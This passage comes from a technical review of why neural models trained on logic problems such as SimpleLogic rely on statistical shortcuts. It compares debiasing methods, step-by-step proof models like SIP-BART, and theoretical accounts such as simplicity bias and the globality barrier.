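Language models now make such edits possible in ordinary language, though without a solver's guarantee. Román Jaimes used the word pairs most strongly associated with a label to choose which premises to rewrite. After the rewrite, the same phrase appears under two conflicting labels. *UNMASK* (2026) instead describes edits that keep the label and remove the cues. In one example, a hypothesis about temples in Nepal contradicts its premise and contains four cues associated with contradiction, including a negation. A single rewrite removes all four and preserves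 the contradiction.

Joshi and He (2022), cited by Serrano and colleagues, found that training on edited examples can make other spurious correlations worse. If an editor changes only the obvious words, a model may learn to rely only on those words.

### When removing a cue leads to another

*When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?* (Ravichander, Stacey and Rei, 2023) examines what a model learns when it is discouraged from using a cue. The researchers planted two cues in the same dataset and discouraged a BERT model from using one of them. The first was a particular word or number that was associated with one label. The second was a match between the two halves of the input, which represented a shortcut unknown to the experimenter. They used six tasks, ranging from comparing two numbers to resolving pronouns with common sense.

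The three methods tested all change the training procedure and leave the examples as they are. The simplest, reweighting, gives less weight to examples that the known cue predicts well. The table shows its results on four tasks. Reliance is the share of predictions that agree with the hidden cue, so 0.5 means no reliance and 1 means complete reliance. Accuracy is measured on examples with neither cue.

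| Task | Reliance on hidden cue, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Which number is greater? | 0.53 → 0.59 | 94.5 → 94.0 |
| Which five numbers have the greater sum? | 0.61 → 0.90 | 83.0 → 80.1 |
| Is a sum divisible by 7, 11 or 13? | 0.69 → 1.00 | 49.9 → 49.9 |
| Whom does a pronoun refer to? | 0.73 → 1.00 | 50.2 → 51.1 |

Reweighting almost completely removed the model's reliance on the known cue in every task, so anyone testing for that cue alone would have concluded that the method worked. On the two hardest tasks, however, the model switched entirely to the hidden cue and still performed at chance.

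Only two of the three debiasing methods that Ravichander and colleagues tested consistently increased reliance on the hidden cue, although they write that debiasing in general did so. These two are reweighting and training BERT in combination with a model that uses only the cue. The third method, which makes BERT less confident on examples that the cue predicts, slightly reduced that reliance on three of the six tasks. It did not make the hard tasks learnable either.

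A second set of experiments left out the hidden cue, so removing the known one left no planted shortcut. With reweighting, accuracy on the number-comparison task rose from 86.7 to 95.5 per cent, but on the divisibility and pronoun tasks it stayed within about two points of chance. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that debiasing can help when a model is able to learn the task but takes a shortcut instead, but can't be expected to help when the model is unable to learn the task.

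The r2 results follow the same pattern. Most models trained on answers alone could not learn from the paired problems, but models that were also trained to write traces could. Removing cues improved these models' accuracy on LP. Whether a model can learn a task therefore depends partly on how it is trained.

*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) applies this idea to the choice of training problems. The task is to decide which points in a network are connected. The model's number of layers limits how long a path it can follow. Training on networks with longer paths pushes the model towards heuristics, because the correct algorithm can't handle those networks within the available layers. The paper recommends removing them from the training data. In a simplified one-layer transformer that could follow paths of up to three steps, allowing four-step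 paths was enough to make the algorithm hard to learn. Training only on very short paths also failed, because the model did not generalise to longer ones.

If the theoretical limit applied in practice, this filter would remove nothing from SimpleLogic for BERT-base, because even the deepest problems are well within that limit. But a fine-tuned BERT may be able to use fewer of its layers for reasoning than the constructed one does, in which case the deepest problems in its training set could encourage shortcuts.

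## Does training on proof steps avoid the shortcuts?

Training on single proof steps avoids the shortcuts almost completely, but training on whole proofs does not. Enström and colleagues left the biased SimpleLogic problems as they were and changed what the model learns to write. One BART model names a single applicable rule at a time, while an ordinary computer program keeps the list of proved facts. This system labelled at least 99.8 per cent of problems correctly on each of the nine combinations of training and test set. Another BART model, which writes the whole proof at once, did worse than BERT on seven of the nine.

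### Adding proofs to the data

Enström and colleagues ran forward chaining on every problem in RP, LP and RP_b and recorded the rules it applied. Each run stopped when it reached the query or when no rule gave anything new. They cut these records into single steps, which produced 3,986,165 training examples. Each example's input is a problem in its current state, and its output is either one applicable rule or, at the last step, the word True or False.

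SIP-BART (Symbolic Iterative Proof) trains on these single steps. WP-BART (Whole-Proof) receives the original problem and writes a complete proof ending in TRUE or FALSE. Its training proofs come from backward chaining, which searches from the query back to the facts. Both models start from the same pretrained BART. Enström and colleagues trained one model of each kind on each of the three sets.

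The earlier puzzle about Alice shows how SIP-BART works. Alice is nervous and elegant, there are three rules, and the query is whether she is courageous. A run could go like this:

1. The network reads the problem and names the rule "if nervous, then talkative". The program confirms that the rule exists and that its condition is a fact, then adds "talkative" to the facts.
2. The network reads the rewritten problem, which now has three facts, and names "if nervous and elegant, then courageous". The program adds "courageous".
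3. The network finds the query among the facts and writes True, which ends the run.

If the query were "perfect", the network should write False at the third step, because no remaining rule applies. If the network output "if modern and nervous, then perfect" instead, the program would find that "modern" is not a fact, record the mistake, leave the problem unchanged and run the network again, with a limit of 100 rounds.

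### Accuracy of the two models

The table gives overall accuracy in per cent, with the BERT classifiers from the same study for comparison.

| Training → test | BERT | WP-BART | SIP-BART |
|---|---|---|---|
| LP → LP | 98.6 | 93.9 | 99.98 |
| LP → RP | 75.0 | 80.6 | 99.87 |
| LP → RP_b | 72.7 | 81.4 | 99.81 |
| RP → LP | 84.7 | 75.2 | 99.99 |
| RP → RP | 98.5 | 84.5 | 99.99 |
| RP → RP_b | 96.4 | 85.5 | 100 |
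| RP_b → LP | 87.5 | 83.2 | 99.99 |
| RP_b → RP | 98.8 | 88.7 | 99.98 |
| RP_b → RP_b | 97.9 | 89.9 | 99.99 |

SIP-BART's accuracy hardly depends on depth. Its lowest score at any depth was 99.25 per cent, for the LP-trained version on RP_b problems of depth 6. On LP problems of depth 6, the RP-trained version got every answer right, while WP-BART scored 63.4 per cent and BERT 50.0 per cent. Balancing the number of rules made no visible difference to SIP-BART, since the versions trained on RP and RP_b both scored 99.99 per cent on LP.

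WP-BART did poorly even on new problems from the generator that produced its training data. The RP-trained version scored 84.5 per cent on RP, 14 points below BERT. About three-quarters of its errors were unprovable queries that it labelled True. At depth 0, where 80 per cent of RP queries are True, it scored 84.3 per cent, hardly better than answering True every time. Enström and colleagues suggest that failed proofs may have been difficult for WP-BART to learn, which would fit these errors.

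They also conclude that WP-BART still tends to associate the number of rules with the answer, because its accuracy on LP rose from 75.2 to 83.2 per cent when it was trained on RP_b instead of RP. But if the RP-trained WP-BART relied on the number of rules, it should have done worse on RP_b than on RP, as the RP-trained BERT did, and it did one point better. Training on RP_b also raised WP-BART's accuracy on RP by 4.2 points, so RP_b may have been better training data for this model, or that training run may have happened to go better. WP-BART clearly did not learn to apply the rules reliably, but the evidence that it relied on the number of rules is weak.

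The LP-trained WP-BART made the opposite mistake and answered False too often. On RP, it correctly labelled 74 per cent of the provable queries True at depth 2, 35 per cent at depth 3 and only 3 per cent at depth 6. Its accuracy at depth 6 was still 76.5 per cent, because 76 per cent of the queries at that depth are unprovable. Enström and colleagues attribute these errors to the link between depth and label. However, the model almost never labelled an unprovable query True, at any depth. A model that searched for a proof but stopped after two or three steps would produce the same pattern, so the errors do not prove that it used a shortcut.

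### SIP-BART's remaining errors

A model can reach the correct label through a faulty proof, so Enström and colleagues also checked each step that SIP-BART proposed. In every combination of training and test set, more than 99 per cent of its proofs had no faulty or missing steps. They sorted the errors into four types, and the table shows the percentage of proofs with each type in three of the combinations.

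| Error | RP → LP | LP → RP | LP → RP_b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existing rule | 0.018 | 0.661 | 0.868 |
| Inapplicable rule | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |
| Spurious match | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Unexhausted search space | 0 | 0.021 | 0.021 |

A non-existing rule is one that the problem does not contain. Usually the network copied a real rule but left out a condition, such as "charming" in one example. In other cases it replaced a word with a synonym, such as "fearless" with "courageous". Pretraining on ordinary text explains the synonyms, because words with similar meanings are often interchangeable there, whereas in SimpleLogic they are unrelated predicates.

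These errors were much more common when the LP-trained model was tested on RP or RP_b, so SIP-BART's errors depend partly on which generator produced the problems. Rule length may be one reason. In the versions of the datasets that Vompa and Tammet generated, rules have 2.00 conditions on average in RP and 1.68 in LP. A model trained mostly on short rules could be more likely to drop a condition from a long one.

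In at most 0.018 per cent of proofs, the network used an inapplicable rule, one that appears in the problem but has at least one condition still unproved. The input lists the query first, then the rules and then the facts, and the network sometimes mistook the conclusion of the last rule for a fact. Different symbols mark conclusions and facts, so the network had apparently learned to rely partly on position. Enström and colleagues propose shuffling the parts of the input to remove this small shortcut.

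In a spurious match, the network writes True too early because it confuses the query with a synonym. In one case, the query was "cute" and the network stopped after proving "adorable". The rate of spurious matches never exceeded 0.007 per cent. The program does not check the final verdict, although comparing the query with the list of facts would catch every such error.

An unexhausted search space means that the network wrote False while a rule still applied. Typically it had missed only one applicable rule. Most of these queries were unprovable, so the label was still correct for them. Enström and colleagues suggest having the network propose several rules at once and letting the program check whether any is valid.

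On RP, 0.13 per cent of the LP-trained model's labels were wrong, but spurious matches and unexhausted searches together affected at most 0.025 per cent of its proofs. The other wrong labels must come from runs that ended without a verdict, which Enström and colleagues count as errors. After a rejected step, the network receives the same input as before, so in these runs it probably repeated the same faulty rule until the program reached its limit.

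### Why single steps leave little use for shortcuts

The number of rules in a problem helps to predict whether the query is provable, but it doesn't help to find a rule whose conditions are all among the facts. In most of SIP-BART's training examples, the model only has to find such a rule. The label appears only in the last step, when either the query is among the facts or no rule applies, so the answer is easy to read off. The number of rules still correlates with the label in the RP problems, but learning this correlation would hardly reduce the training error.

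*LAMBADA* (2022) makes the same argument about a system that works backwards from a query to prove it, giving a language model a series of small tasks. The parts that handle these tasks cannot exploit a correlation between the problem and its final label, but a model that writes a whole chain of reasoning can. In the paper's tests, models prompted to write such chains often reached the right label through a wrong proof, sometimes by inventing a rule. The word "not" in a query was a strong cue to the label in the dataset used.

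Enström and colleagues explain SIP-BART's success by "locality", an idea they take from *Why think step by step?* (2023). According to that paper, a model can easily learn the relation between two things that often occur together in its training data. If they seldom do, it can connect them through intermediate steps. For example, a model answers a question about the climate of France's capital better if it first states that the capital is Paris, because text about Paris often mentions its climate. This account does not carry over directly to SimpleLogic, where the adjectives are random and no two of them tend to occur together. Enström and colleagues seem to mean that the next rule depends on only a small part of the input, whereas the label can depend on a long chain of rules spread across it.

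Finding the next rule is therefore a much easier task than judging provability. The network only has to match a few conditions with a list of facts, which is equally hard whether the query is one step away or six. SIP-BART's results show that a small pretrained model can learn one step of forward chaining from biased problems and apply it to problems from another generator. They don't show that the network can carry out several steps by itself, because the program stores every intermediate result. A program that can check whether a rule applies could also go through the rules and solve the whole problem without a network. Enström and colleagues don't claim to compete with such solvers, since they are interested in how language models reason.

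### Does the checker matter?

The program rejects faulty steps and adds each new conclusion to the problem. Rejecting faulty steps contributed very little. When the RP-trained model was tested on LP, the network proposed a non-existing or inapplicable rule in about 0.022 per cent of proofs, or roughly six of the 28,000 in the test set. In all the others, a program that accepted every proposal would have done the same thing, so rejection can't explain why SIP-BART scored 25 points higher than WP-BART on that test. Even in the worst combination of training and test data, the network made such proposals in fewer than 0.9 per cent of proofs.

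*SymStep* (2026) reports a similar result for a large language model that solves logic puzzles one deduction at a time. The model reached 72 per cent accuracy when each deduction was checked, and 100 per cent without any checking when it was pointed to the part of the puzzle with the fewest remaining possibilities. With that guidance, its deductions were nearly always correct.

Adding conclusions to the problem could matter much more. It gives the network a clean and complete list of facts at every step, so the network never has to search through a long proof for facts it has already derived. WP-BART doesn't get this list. The two models also differ in proof direction and in the number of training examples, since WP-BART gets one example per problem and SIP-BART gets one per step. Enström and colleagues think the larger number of examples probably partly explains SIP-BART's success.

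*Approximating Reasoning with Transformer Language Models*, the master's thesis on which the paper is based, acknowledges that the two approaches are not fully comparable. It proposes training a purely neural model and a neuro-symbolic one, meaning a network combined with a conventional program, on proofs that both run forwards from the facts. To separate all the effects, an experimenter would need three versions of the same BART, trained on the same forward proofs:

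- one that writes the whole proof in one go
- one that writes single steps, with a simple loop that copies each conclusion into the problem unchecked
- one that writes single steps, with SIP-BART's checker

Comparing the two single-step versions would measure the effect of checking, which should be tiny. Comparing the whole-proof version with the unchecked loop would measure the effect of working in single steps with an updated list of facts. Nobody seems to have run this experiment on SimpleLogic.

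### Evidence from related experiments

In *ProofWriter*, Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020) came close to comparing whole-proof generation with an unchecked step-by-step loop. They trained T5 on puzzles with facts and rules in English. One version wrote the answer and the whole proof at once. The other wrote one new conclusion at a time, and a loop added each conclusion to the text without checking it. After training on proofs of up to three steps, the whole-proof version answered 72.9 per cent of five-step questions correctly and the single-step version 98.9 per cent. Their rates of complete, correct proofs were 27.4 and 87.8 per cent respectively.

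Single-step training can therefore work very well without a checker. But this T5 has 11 billion parameters, about a hundred times as many as BERT-base, and the test changed the depth of the problems instead of their statistical cues. The whole-proof model also wrote its answer before its proof, so it could not use the proof to find the answer.

Proof direction is another possible cause of WP-BART's failure. In *Measuring Systematic Generalization in Neural Proof Generation with Transformers* (2020), models usually answered more accurately after writing backward proofs than after writing forward ones. This doesn't show that writing backward proofs helped WP-BART, because the backward proofs in that study gave the answer in their first step and WP-BART's give it at the end. Some models in the study did best with no proof at all, possibly because the proofs they wrote were often invalid. Invalid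 proofs could also explain why WP-BART scored lower than BERT.

Whole-proof training can still work when the problems change. Pan and colleagues trained transformers to write out the complete search for a solution to 3-SAT problems, including wrong guesses and backtracking, with no checker. The models also solved problems from other generators, but struggled when the number of variables was one they had not seen in training. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024), a model learned to write out a search for a path between two points in a network. It was soon perfect on its training distribution, where connected points were always 6 links apart. It failed when they were 12 links apart in a network of the same size, because it had also learned how long its search should be.

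Vompa and Tammet's models come closest to the missing whole-proof version when they write out their traces, with no checker, instead of answering directly. Removing the cues with edited problem pairs raised their accuracy in this setting by an average of 3.7 points, about half the gain when models that had also trained on traces answered directly. Removing the cues should not have helped if writing a trace made them useless, but with a standard deviation of 4.3 points, the gain is too uncertain to show that models writing whole traces still relied on the cues.

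## Do shortcuts prevent a model from learning the rules?

Shortcuts probably slow a model down in learning the rules, and they can leave the learning incomplete, but they don't seem to be the main obstacle. Zhang and colleagues write that statistical features "can hinder the model from learning the correct reasoning function". The argument for this has three steps:

1. A cue that predicts the label lowers the training error, so training favours a model that uses it.
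2. Training finds simple predictors before complicated ones, so the model picks up the cue before the rules.
3. Once the cue has lowered the error, little pressure remains to learn the rules.

### How much a cue lowers the loss

Gradient descent trains a model by changing its parameters a little at a time in whatever direction lowers the loss, a measure of error. For a classifier, the loss on one problem is −ln p nats, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label. With two labels, a model that has learned nothing gives each a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69 nats.

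Among RP problems with 80 rules, 92.7 per cent are True. A model that looks only at the number of rules can give True a probability of 0.927 on all of them, which brings the average loss down to

−(0.927 × ln 0.927 + 0.073 × ln 0.073) ≈ 0.26 nats

Learning the rules could then save at most another 0.26 nats on these problems, instead of 0.69.

A model that only counts rules still has a loss of 0.69 nats on problems with 38 rules, because half of their labels are True. Across all the RP problems that Vompa and Tammet generated, the number of rules has a correlation of 0.277 with the label. If that relationship is linear, using it lowers the average loss by only about 0.04 nats, so this cue alone can't much reduce the pressure to learn the rules. Shortcuts could prevent a model from learning the rules only if it combined many cues, or if it reasoned correctly on short chains and used cues for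 the rest.

The second step relies on simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple features over complex ones. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier studies that disagree about how long this bias lasts. Kalimeris and colleagues (2019) found that networks first make predictions close to those of the best linear predictor and learn more complex features later. Shah and colleagues (2020) found that networks kept relying on a simple feature to the end of training, even when a complex one predicted the label equally well or slightly better. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) makes the stronger claim that simplicity bias often prevents networks from learning complex features under standard training.

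### Three claims about cues

The argument can support claims of very different strength:

- Models use cues.
- Cues slow the learning of the rules or make it less complete.
- Cues are the main obstacle, so a model would learn the rules if someone removed them.

There is good evidence that models use cues. BERT trained on RP lost more accuracy than BERT trained on RP_b when the number of rules stopped predicting the label. But this doesn't show what the model would have learned without the cue.

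The gain on LP after training on RP_b is some evidence that cues slow or reduce learning, but it comes from one training run per dataset in each of two studies, and the balancing also changed the mix of problems. A cleaner test needs an artificial task in which the experimenter can change only the cue.

### Measuring the delay in Boolean tasks

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, built such a task from strings of +1s and −1s. One group of positions determines the true feature, which always equals the label. A second group determines the cue, which agrees with the label with probability λ. The cue doesn't help predict the label at λ = 0.5 and always matches it at λ = 1. The remaining positions are noise.

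They used two kinds of function for both the cue and the true feature. A parity function multiplies all the numbers in its group, so changing any one sign flips the result. The time needed to learn it grows exponentially with the size of the group. A staircase function of three positions is +1 if

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ ≥ 0

and −1 otherwise. A network can learn it one term at a time, so the training time grows much more slowly with size. The sizes of the groups control how much simpler the cue is than the true feature. In one setting, the cue was the parity of 4 positions and the true feature the parity of 10.

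Qiu and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 100 neurons on a continuous supply of new examples. They counted how many rounds of 10,000 examples the network needed before its output reached a correlation of 0.95 with the true feature (97.5 per cent accuracy) on strings where the cue was useless.

The cue made little difference up to a λ of about 0.8, but training time rose sharply beyond that. Simpler cues caused longer delays, though even a cue almost as complex as the true feature slowed learning substantially. With unlimited data, the network still learned the true feature perfectly in the end, even when λ was 0.99.

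With a fixed set of examples, a shortcut can permanently limit how well a network learns the true feature, instead of only delaying it. In one experiment, the true feature was a 14-position staircase and the training set had 60,000 strings. The network reached a correlation of 0.76 with the true feature (88 per cent accuracy) without a useful cue, but only 0.56 (78 per cent) when the cue was a 10-position staircase and λ was 0.9.

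Qiu and colleagues then retrained only the last layer on balanced data, which lets a network make better use of features it has already learned. Accuracy rose to 81 per cent, recovering only 3 of the 10 lost points, so the network had probably learned the true feature less well rather than just failing to use it. This experiment is closer to BERT's situation than the one with unlimited data, because Zhang and colleagues trained BERT on 20 passes through a fixed dataset.

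### Why the delay depends on the strength of the cue

The theory in *Complexity Matters* concerns parity functions. At the start of training, the gradient towards the cue is larger than the gradient towards the true feature by a factor of roughly

(2λ − 1) × n^((c − s)/2)

where n is the length of the string, c the number of positions in the true feature and s the number in the cue. The network therefore learns the cue first if it is much simpler and λ is well above one half.

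*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a similar condition in another simplified model of training, where the network at first learns the cue faster than the true feature if βₛ(2α − 1) > β_c. Here βₛ and β_c are the strengths of the cue and the true feature, and α measures how reliably the cue goes with the label. Both conditions fit the threshold in the experiments, since a weak correlation can cancel out a simple cue's advantage.

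Once the network has learned the cue, its best strategy is to give the cue's answer a probability of λ. When the cue is right, which happens in a share λ of examples, the prediction is off by 1 − λ. When the cue is wrong, in the remaining 1 − λ of examples, the prediction is off by λ. The average error is therefore 2λ(1 − λ), compared with one half for a network that has learned nothing. The gradient towards the true feature shrinks in the same proportion, to

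4λ(1 − λ)

times its original size. This factor reaches zero only when the cue is perfect.

A cue of strength λ has a correlation of 2λ − 1 with the label, so the formula also roughly estimates how much the cues in SimpleLogic should matter. The first two rows of the table use the correlations in Vompa and Tammet's RP data.

| Cue | Correlation with label | Equivalent λ | Share of gradient left |
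|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rules in RP | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| Number of rules that conclude the query in RP | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Boolean cue at the threshold | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Strong Boolean cue | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Nearly perfect Boolean cue | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

Both RP cues are weaker than the cues that seriously delayed learning in the Boolean experiments. The comparison is loose, because a count takes many values and some predict the label much better than others. A model can also combine cues. Most of Vompa and Tammet's models trained on answers alone got nearly 90 per cent of RP problems right but did little better than chance on LP. If they relied entirely on cues, those cues together were about as strong as a Boolean cue with λ = 0.9. A cue that strong would leave roughly a third of the gradient, which would slow learning considerably but not stop it.

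The factor 4λ(1 − λ) rests on the assumption that one part of the network computes the cue and the rest has learned nothing yet. Qiu and colleagues found that separate groups of neurons handled the cue and the true feature, but in the staircase tasks the network learned both at the same time, so the second step of the blocking argument doesn't always hold. The network also kept the cue after learning the true feature, especially when λ was high. So a model that relies somewhat on cues may also have learned the rules.

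### When a cue does block learning

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that a nearly perfect cue can keep a network from learning the true feature within the usual amount of data. In the task, the label depends on whether two positions differ, and a third position is the cue. The theorem applies when exceptions to the cue become rarer than 1/log d as the input length d grows. After training on about as many examples as it would need to learn the task without the cue, the network still gets nearly every exception wrong.

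LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true feature if the share of exceptions stays constant. RP has many exceptions to the rule-count shortcut. Even among examples with 80 rules, 7.3 per cent are labelled False. The theorem gives no numerical threshold for a dataset of fixed size, but RP looks more like a case where learning is slow than one where it fails.

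The delays above were found with plain stochastic gradient descent, but language models normally train with Adam, which scales each parameter's step separately. Vasudeva and colleagues compared the two on a Boolean task with an 8-position staircase as the true feature, a single position as the cue and λ = 0.9. After refitting the last layer, they measured a correlation with the true feature of 0.87 for Adam and 0.51 for plain gradient descent, at comparable training loss. Estimates from plain gradient descent may therefore overstate how much cues hold back a model like BERT.

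In Qiu and colleagues' image experiments, pretrained networks were largely insensitive to the cue, even when it was strong. That result may not carry over to logic puzzles. A network pretrained on a large image collection can already recognise much of what distinguishes a truck from a car, but BERT's pretraining on ordinary text is unlikely to have taught it much about forward chaining.

### Are cues the main obstacle?

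Several results don't fit the idea that shortcuts prevent a model from learning the rules. If they did, a model trained on biased data should fail to learn the rules, and removing the cues should let it succeed.

BERT trained on ordinary RP scored above 99 per cent on LP at depths 0 to 2, so the cues in RP did not stop it from learning something about short chains that transfers to LP. BERT trained on RP_b still failed on many LP problems at depth 6. This is only moderately strong evidence, because RP_b balances one cue and leaves the others in place.

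SIP-BART learned to apply single rules almost perfectly from the same biased problems, although this doesn't show that cues are harmless to a model that has to predict the label directly.

Vompa and Tammet's experiments are more informative because they varied the cues and the guidance separately. Each figure in the table is the average accuracy, in per cent, of four models that answered LP problems directly.

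| Training | Cues left in | Cues reduced by r2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 58.2 | 57.6 |
| Answers and traces | 73.2 | 80.3 |

Adding traces raised accuracy by 15 points with all the cues still in the data, whereas r2 helped only models that also had traces. These results support the claim that cues make learning less complete, but not that they are the main obstacle.

Traces helped even more after r2 had removed most of the cues, raising accuracy from 57.6 to 80.3 per cent. Their benefit therefore cannot come only from reducing the model's reliance on the cues, and something else must have made the task hard to learn from answers alone. The size of this effect might differ under other training settings.

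On larger test problems, with up to 60 predicates and depths of 7 to 12, r2 did help the models trained on answers alone, by 7.8 points (standard deviation 1.3). This gain can't have come from learning the rules, since most of these models could barely solve problems like those in training. More likely, the cues are misleading outside the training range, so a model that guesses can do better than one that uses them.

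The best evidence that shortcuts are the main obstacle is that BERT trained on LP failed on RP problems only one or two steps deep, where long chains can't be to blame. A model trained on LP may never learn to check every condition of a rule, because the rules in LP's hierarchy never mix True and False conditions. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Enström and colleagues trained BERT on a debiased version of LP. Doing so with r2 would be a good test. If BERT then solved short RP problems reliably, shortcuts would be the main cause of its original failure.

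### Long chains are hard to learn from labels alone

A different explanation is that a model gets too little information from the final label to learn how to combine many steps. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe and colleagues call this the globality barrier. They define the globality degree of a task as the smallest number of input symbols that reveals anything appreciable about the label, if one also knows how often each symbol occurs in the whole input. Formally, it is the smallest k for which some set S of k positions satisfies

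I(X[S], P; Y) ≥ n^(−C)

for some constant C. Here I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another, X[S] is the contents of the chosen positions, P is the set of symbol counts, Y is the label and n is the length of the input.

Their example is the cycle task. The input lists the links between 2n points, which form either one loop of 2n points or two separate loops of n points. The model has to decide whether two given points are connected. Any n − 1 links look the same in both cases, so examining fewer than n of them doesn't help. Gradient descent normally improves a model through small changes that each reduce the error. Here, a model that has learned to combine only some of the links does no better than guessing, so there is no gradual path to the solution.

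Abbe and colleagues trained Transformers with 10, 25 and 85 million parameters on this task. The number of training steps needed to reach 95 per cent accuracy grew roughly exponentially with n. The smallest model still failed at n = 7 after 100,000 steps with 512 new examples each, about 51 million in total. The task has no simple cue that a model could use as a shortcut, so shortcuts can't explain these results.

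They contrast it with random networks of 24 points and 24 links, where one can often guess whether two points are connected from how many links each has. A Transformer passed 80 per cent accuracy on these networks after about 2,000 steps, apparently by using this cue. A model can thus learn a shortcut quickly on one version of a task and learn nothing on a version without shortcuts, as most of Vompa and Tammet's answer-only models did on RP and its r2 version.

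Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a Transformer trained from scratch can efficiently learn to beat guessing only if the globality degree stays constant as the input grows. They prove that learning fails for one variant of the cycle task, under technical assumptions. The conjecture doesn't cover pretrained models such as BERT. SimpleLogic also mixes long chains with short ones, and a model can learn part of the method from the short ones. Accuracy should therefore fall gradually with depth, as it did when BERT trained on RP was tested on LP. The barrier can't explain why the same model scored 95.5 per cent on RP problems of depth 6. Cues could explain that score if the model used them where it had not learned to reason.

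Writing out intermediate steps lowers the barrier. To find the product of k numbers directly, a model must consider all k of them. If it writes down the running products

y₁ = x₁, y₂ = y₁x₂, …, yₖ = yₖ₋₁xₖ

each step depends on only two symbols. In the cycle task, writing out a search from one point to the next reduces the globality degree from at least n to 3, and Transformers then learn the task easily.

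Abbe and colleagues got better results by showing the model only the original question and its latest step, instead of everything it had written. This version also worked on paths longer than those in its training data, while the model that saw its full search failed on them. SIP-BART also works from an updated problem at each step, so the globality barrier can explain its success without reference to shortcuts.

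Training BERT to report the round in which forward chaining proves each predicate, as well as the query's label, could distinguish between the two explanations. The problems and their cues would stay the same. If BERT then did as well on LP as on RP, the main obstacle would have been learning to combine steps when given only a single label. If a large gap remained and r2 closed it, the main obstacle would have been the cues. Testing all four combinations of r2 and the extra labels, with and without each, would also show whether the two obstacles make each other worse.

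### Too few easy problems

A model may also fail because its training set has too few easy problems. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a model that writes out its steps. The model trains by reinforcement learning, in which it tries different outputs and receives a reward for good ones. Here, the reward depends only on the final answer.

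Each problem contains two separate chains of n points and a starting point on one of them. The model outputs one point at a time until it reaches the end of either chain, and it receives a reward if that chain contains the starting point. The reward does not depend on whether the model follows the links in order.

Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that a simplified one-layer Transformer learns to follow the chain if enough training problems start near its end. The model then solves problems that start farther from the end than those it trained on. If too few training problems start near the end, its behaviour hardly changes even after exponentially long training.

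The setup suggests why. When the start is one link from the end, a single correct step earns the reward, so training strengthens that step. When the start is far away, an untrained model moves back and forth between the chains and reaches either end about equally often, so the reward provides almost no information about which steps were good.

Easy problems can also help a model that answers directly. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) considers tasks that apply k operations in a row to one of N items. For a broad class of learners that have limited computing time and see only the final answers, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with k. If training starts with single operations and doubles the length at each stage, the number a Transformer needs grows only polynomially with N and k.

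A shortage of easy problems probably doesn't explain BERT's failure on SimpleLogic. The training data contain equal numbers of problems at each depth from 0 to 6, so more than a quarter need at most one step, and BERT learned these well. The order in which BERT saw the problems might still matter, since all depths were mixed together.

To test whether a shortage of easy problems matters, an experimenter could build several RP training sets of the same size with different shares of problems at depths 0 to 2, while keeping the same relationship between the cues and the label. If accuracy on deep LP problems rose with the share of easy ones, the cues could not explain the difference. To test whether order matters, the experimenter could present the same problems from shallow to deep. They would first have to balance the labels at each depth, because most shallow RP problems are True and most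 deep ones are False, so the ordering would otherwise create a new cue.

### Problems that are too hard for the model

Shortcuts may also result from a model's difficulty in learning the rules, rather than cause it. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye and colleagues trained a two-layer Transformer to decide which pairs of points in random 20-point networks are connected by a path. The model was almost perfect on new random networks. But it almost never got every pair right on networks made of two separate ten-point chains, even though no path in them was longer than nine links.

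Their theory concerns a simplified Transformer with L layers, which can follow paths of up to 3^L links, or nine for two layers. They show that the model's parameters divide into two parts. One part combines links into longer paths, which is the correct method. The other counts how many links each point has and treats two points as connected if both have many.

Gradient descent strengthens the correct method when the paths in the training data are short enough. When many paths are too long, it strengthens the counting shortcut, which still often gives the right answer. When Ye and colleagues removed the problems with overly long paths, ordinary Transformers also learned the correct method.

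This explanation and the blocking argument give different predictions for SimpleLogic. Suppose an experimenter removed all RP problems deeper than 4 from the training data and resampled the rest so that the cues predicted the label as strongly as before. If the cues held BERT back, its accuracy on LP problems of depth 3 and 4 should not improve. If the deepest problems had pushed BERT towards shortcuts, its accuracy should rise above the 96.0 and 90.4 per cent it reached when trained on all depths.

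## Does removing shortcuts still help larger models?

Removing shortcuts probably still helps larger models, but less than it helps small ones. The best evidence comes from ordinary language, because nobody seems to have fine-tuned one family of models at several sizes on both RP and RP_b. Zhang and colleagues write that their result "naturally extends to other neural models", but they tested only BERT and T5. *Disentangling Logic* (2024) fine-tuned Qwen1.5 models with 0.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters on logic problems, but it compared abstract problems with problems about everyday subjects rather than biased data with balanced data.

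The missing experiment needs at least four models, a small one and a large one trained on each dataset. It would show whether balancing improves accuracy on LP less for the large model than for the small one. A study that varies only model size can't show this, because large models may make fewer mistakes on LP with or without the cues in their training data.

### Gains by model size in ordinary language

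In *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022) varied both the data and the model. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to generate new labelled sentence pairs like those in SNLI and MNLI, and kept the pairs whose labels a second model predicted with high confidence. They then removed pairs containing the features that most strongly predicted a label, as measured by the z statistic from *Competency Problems*. The features included words and word pairs, the length of the hypothesis, its overlap with the premise, and the prediction of a BERT model given only the hypothesis.

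GPT-2 learned the cues when it was trained on SNLI. About 85 per cent of the pairs it then wrote would have failed the filter, so Wu and colleagues trained it further to avoid the biased features.

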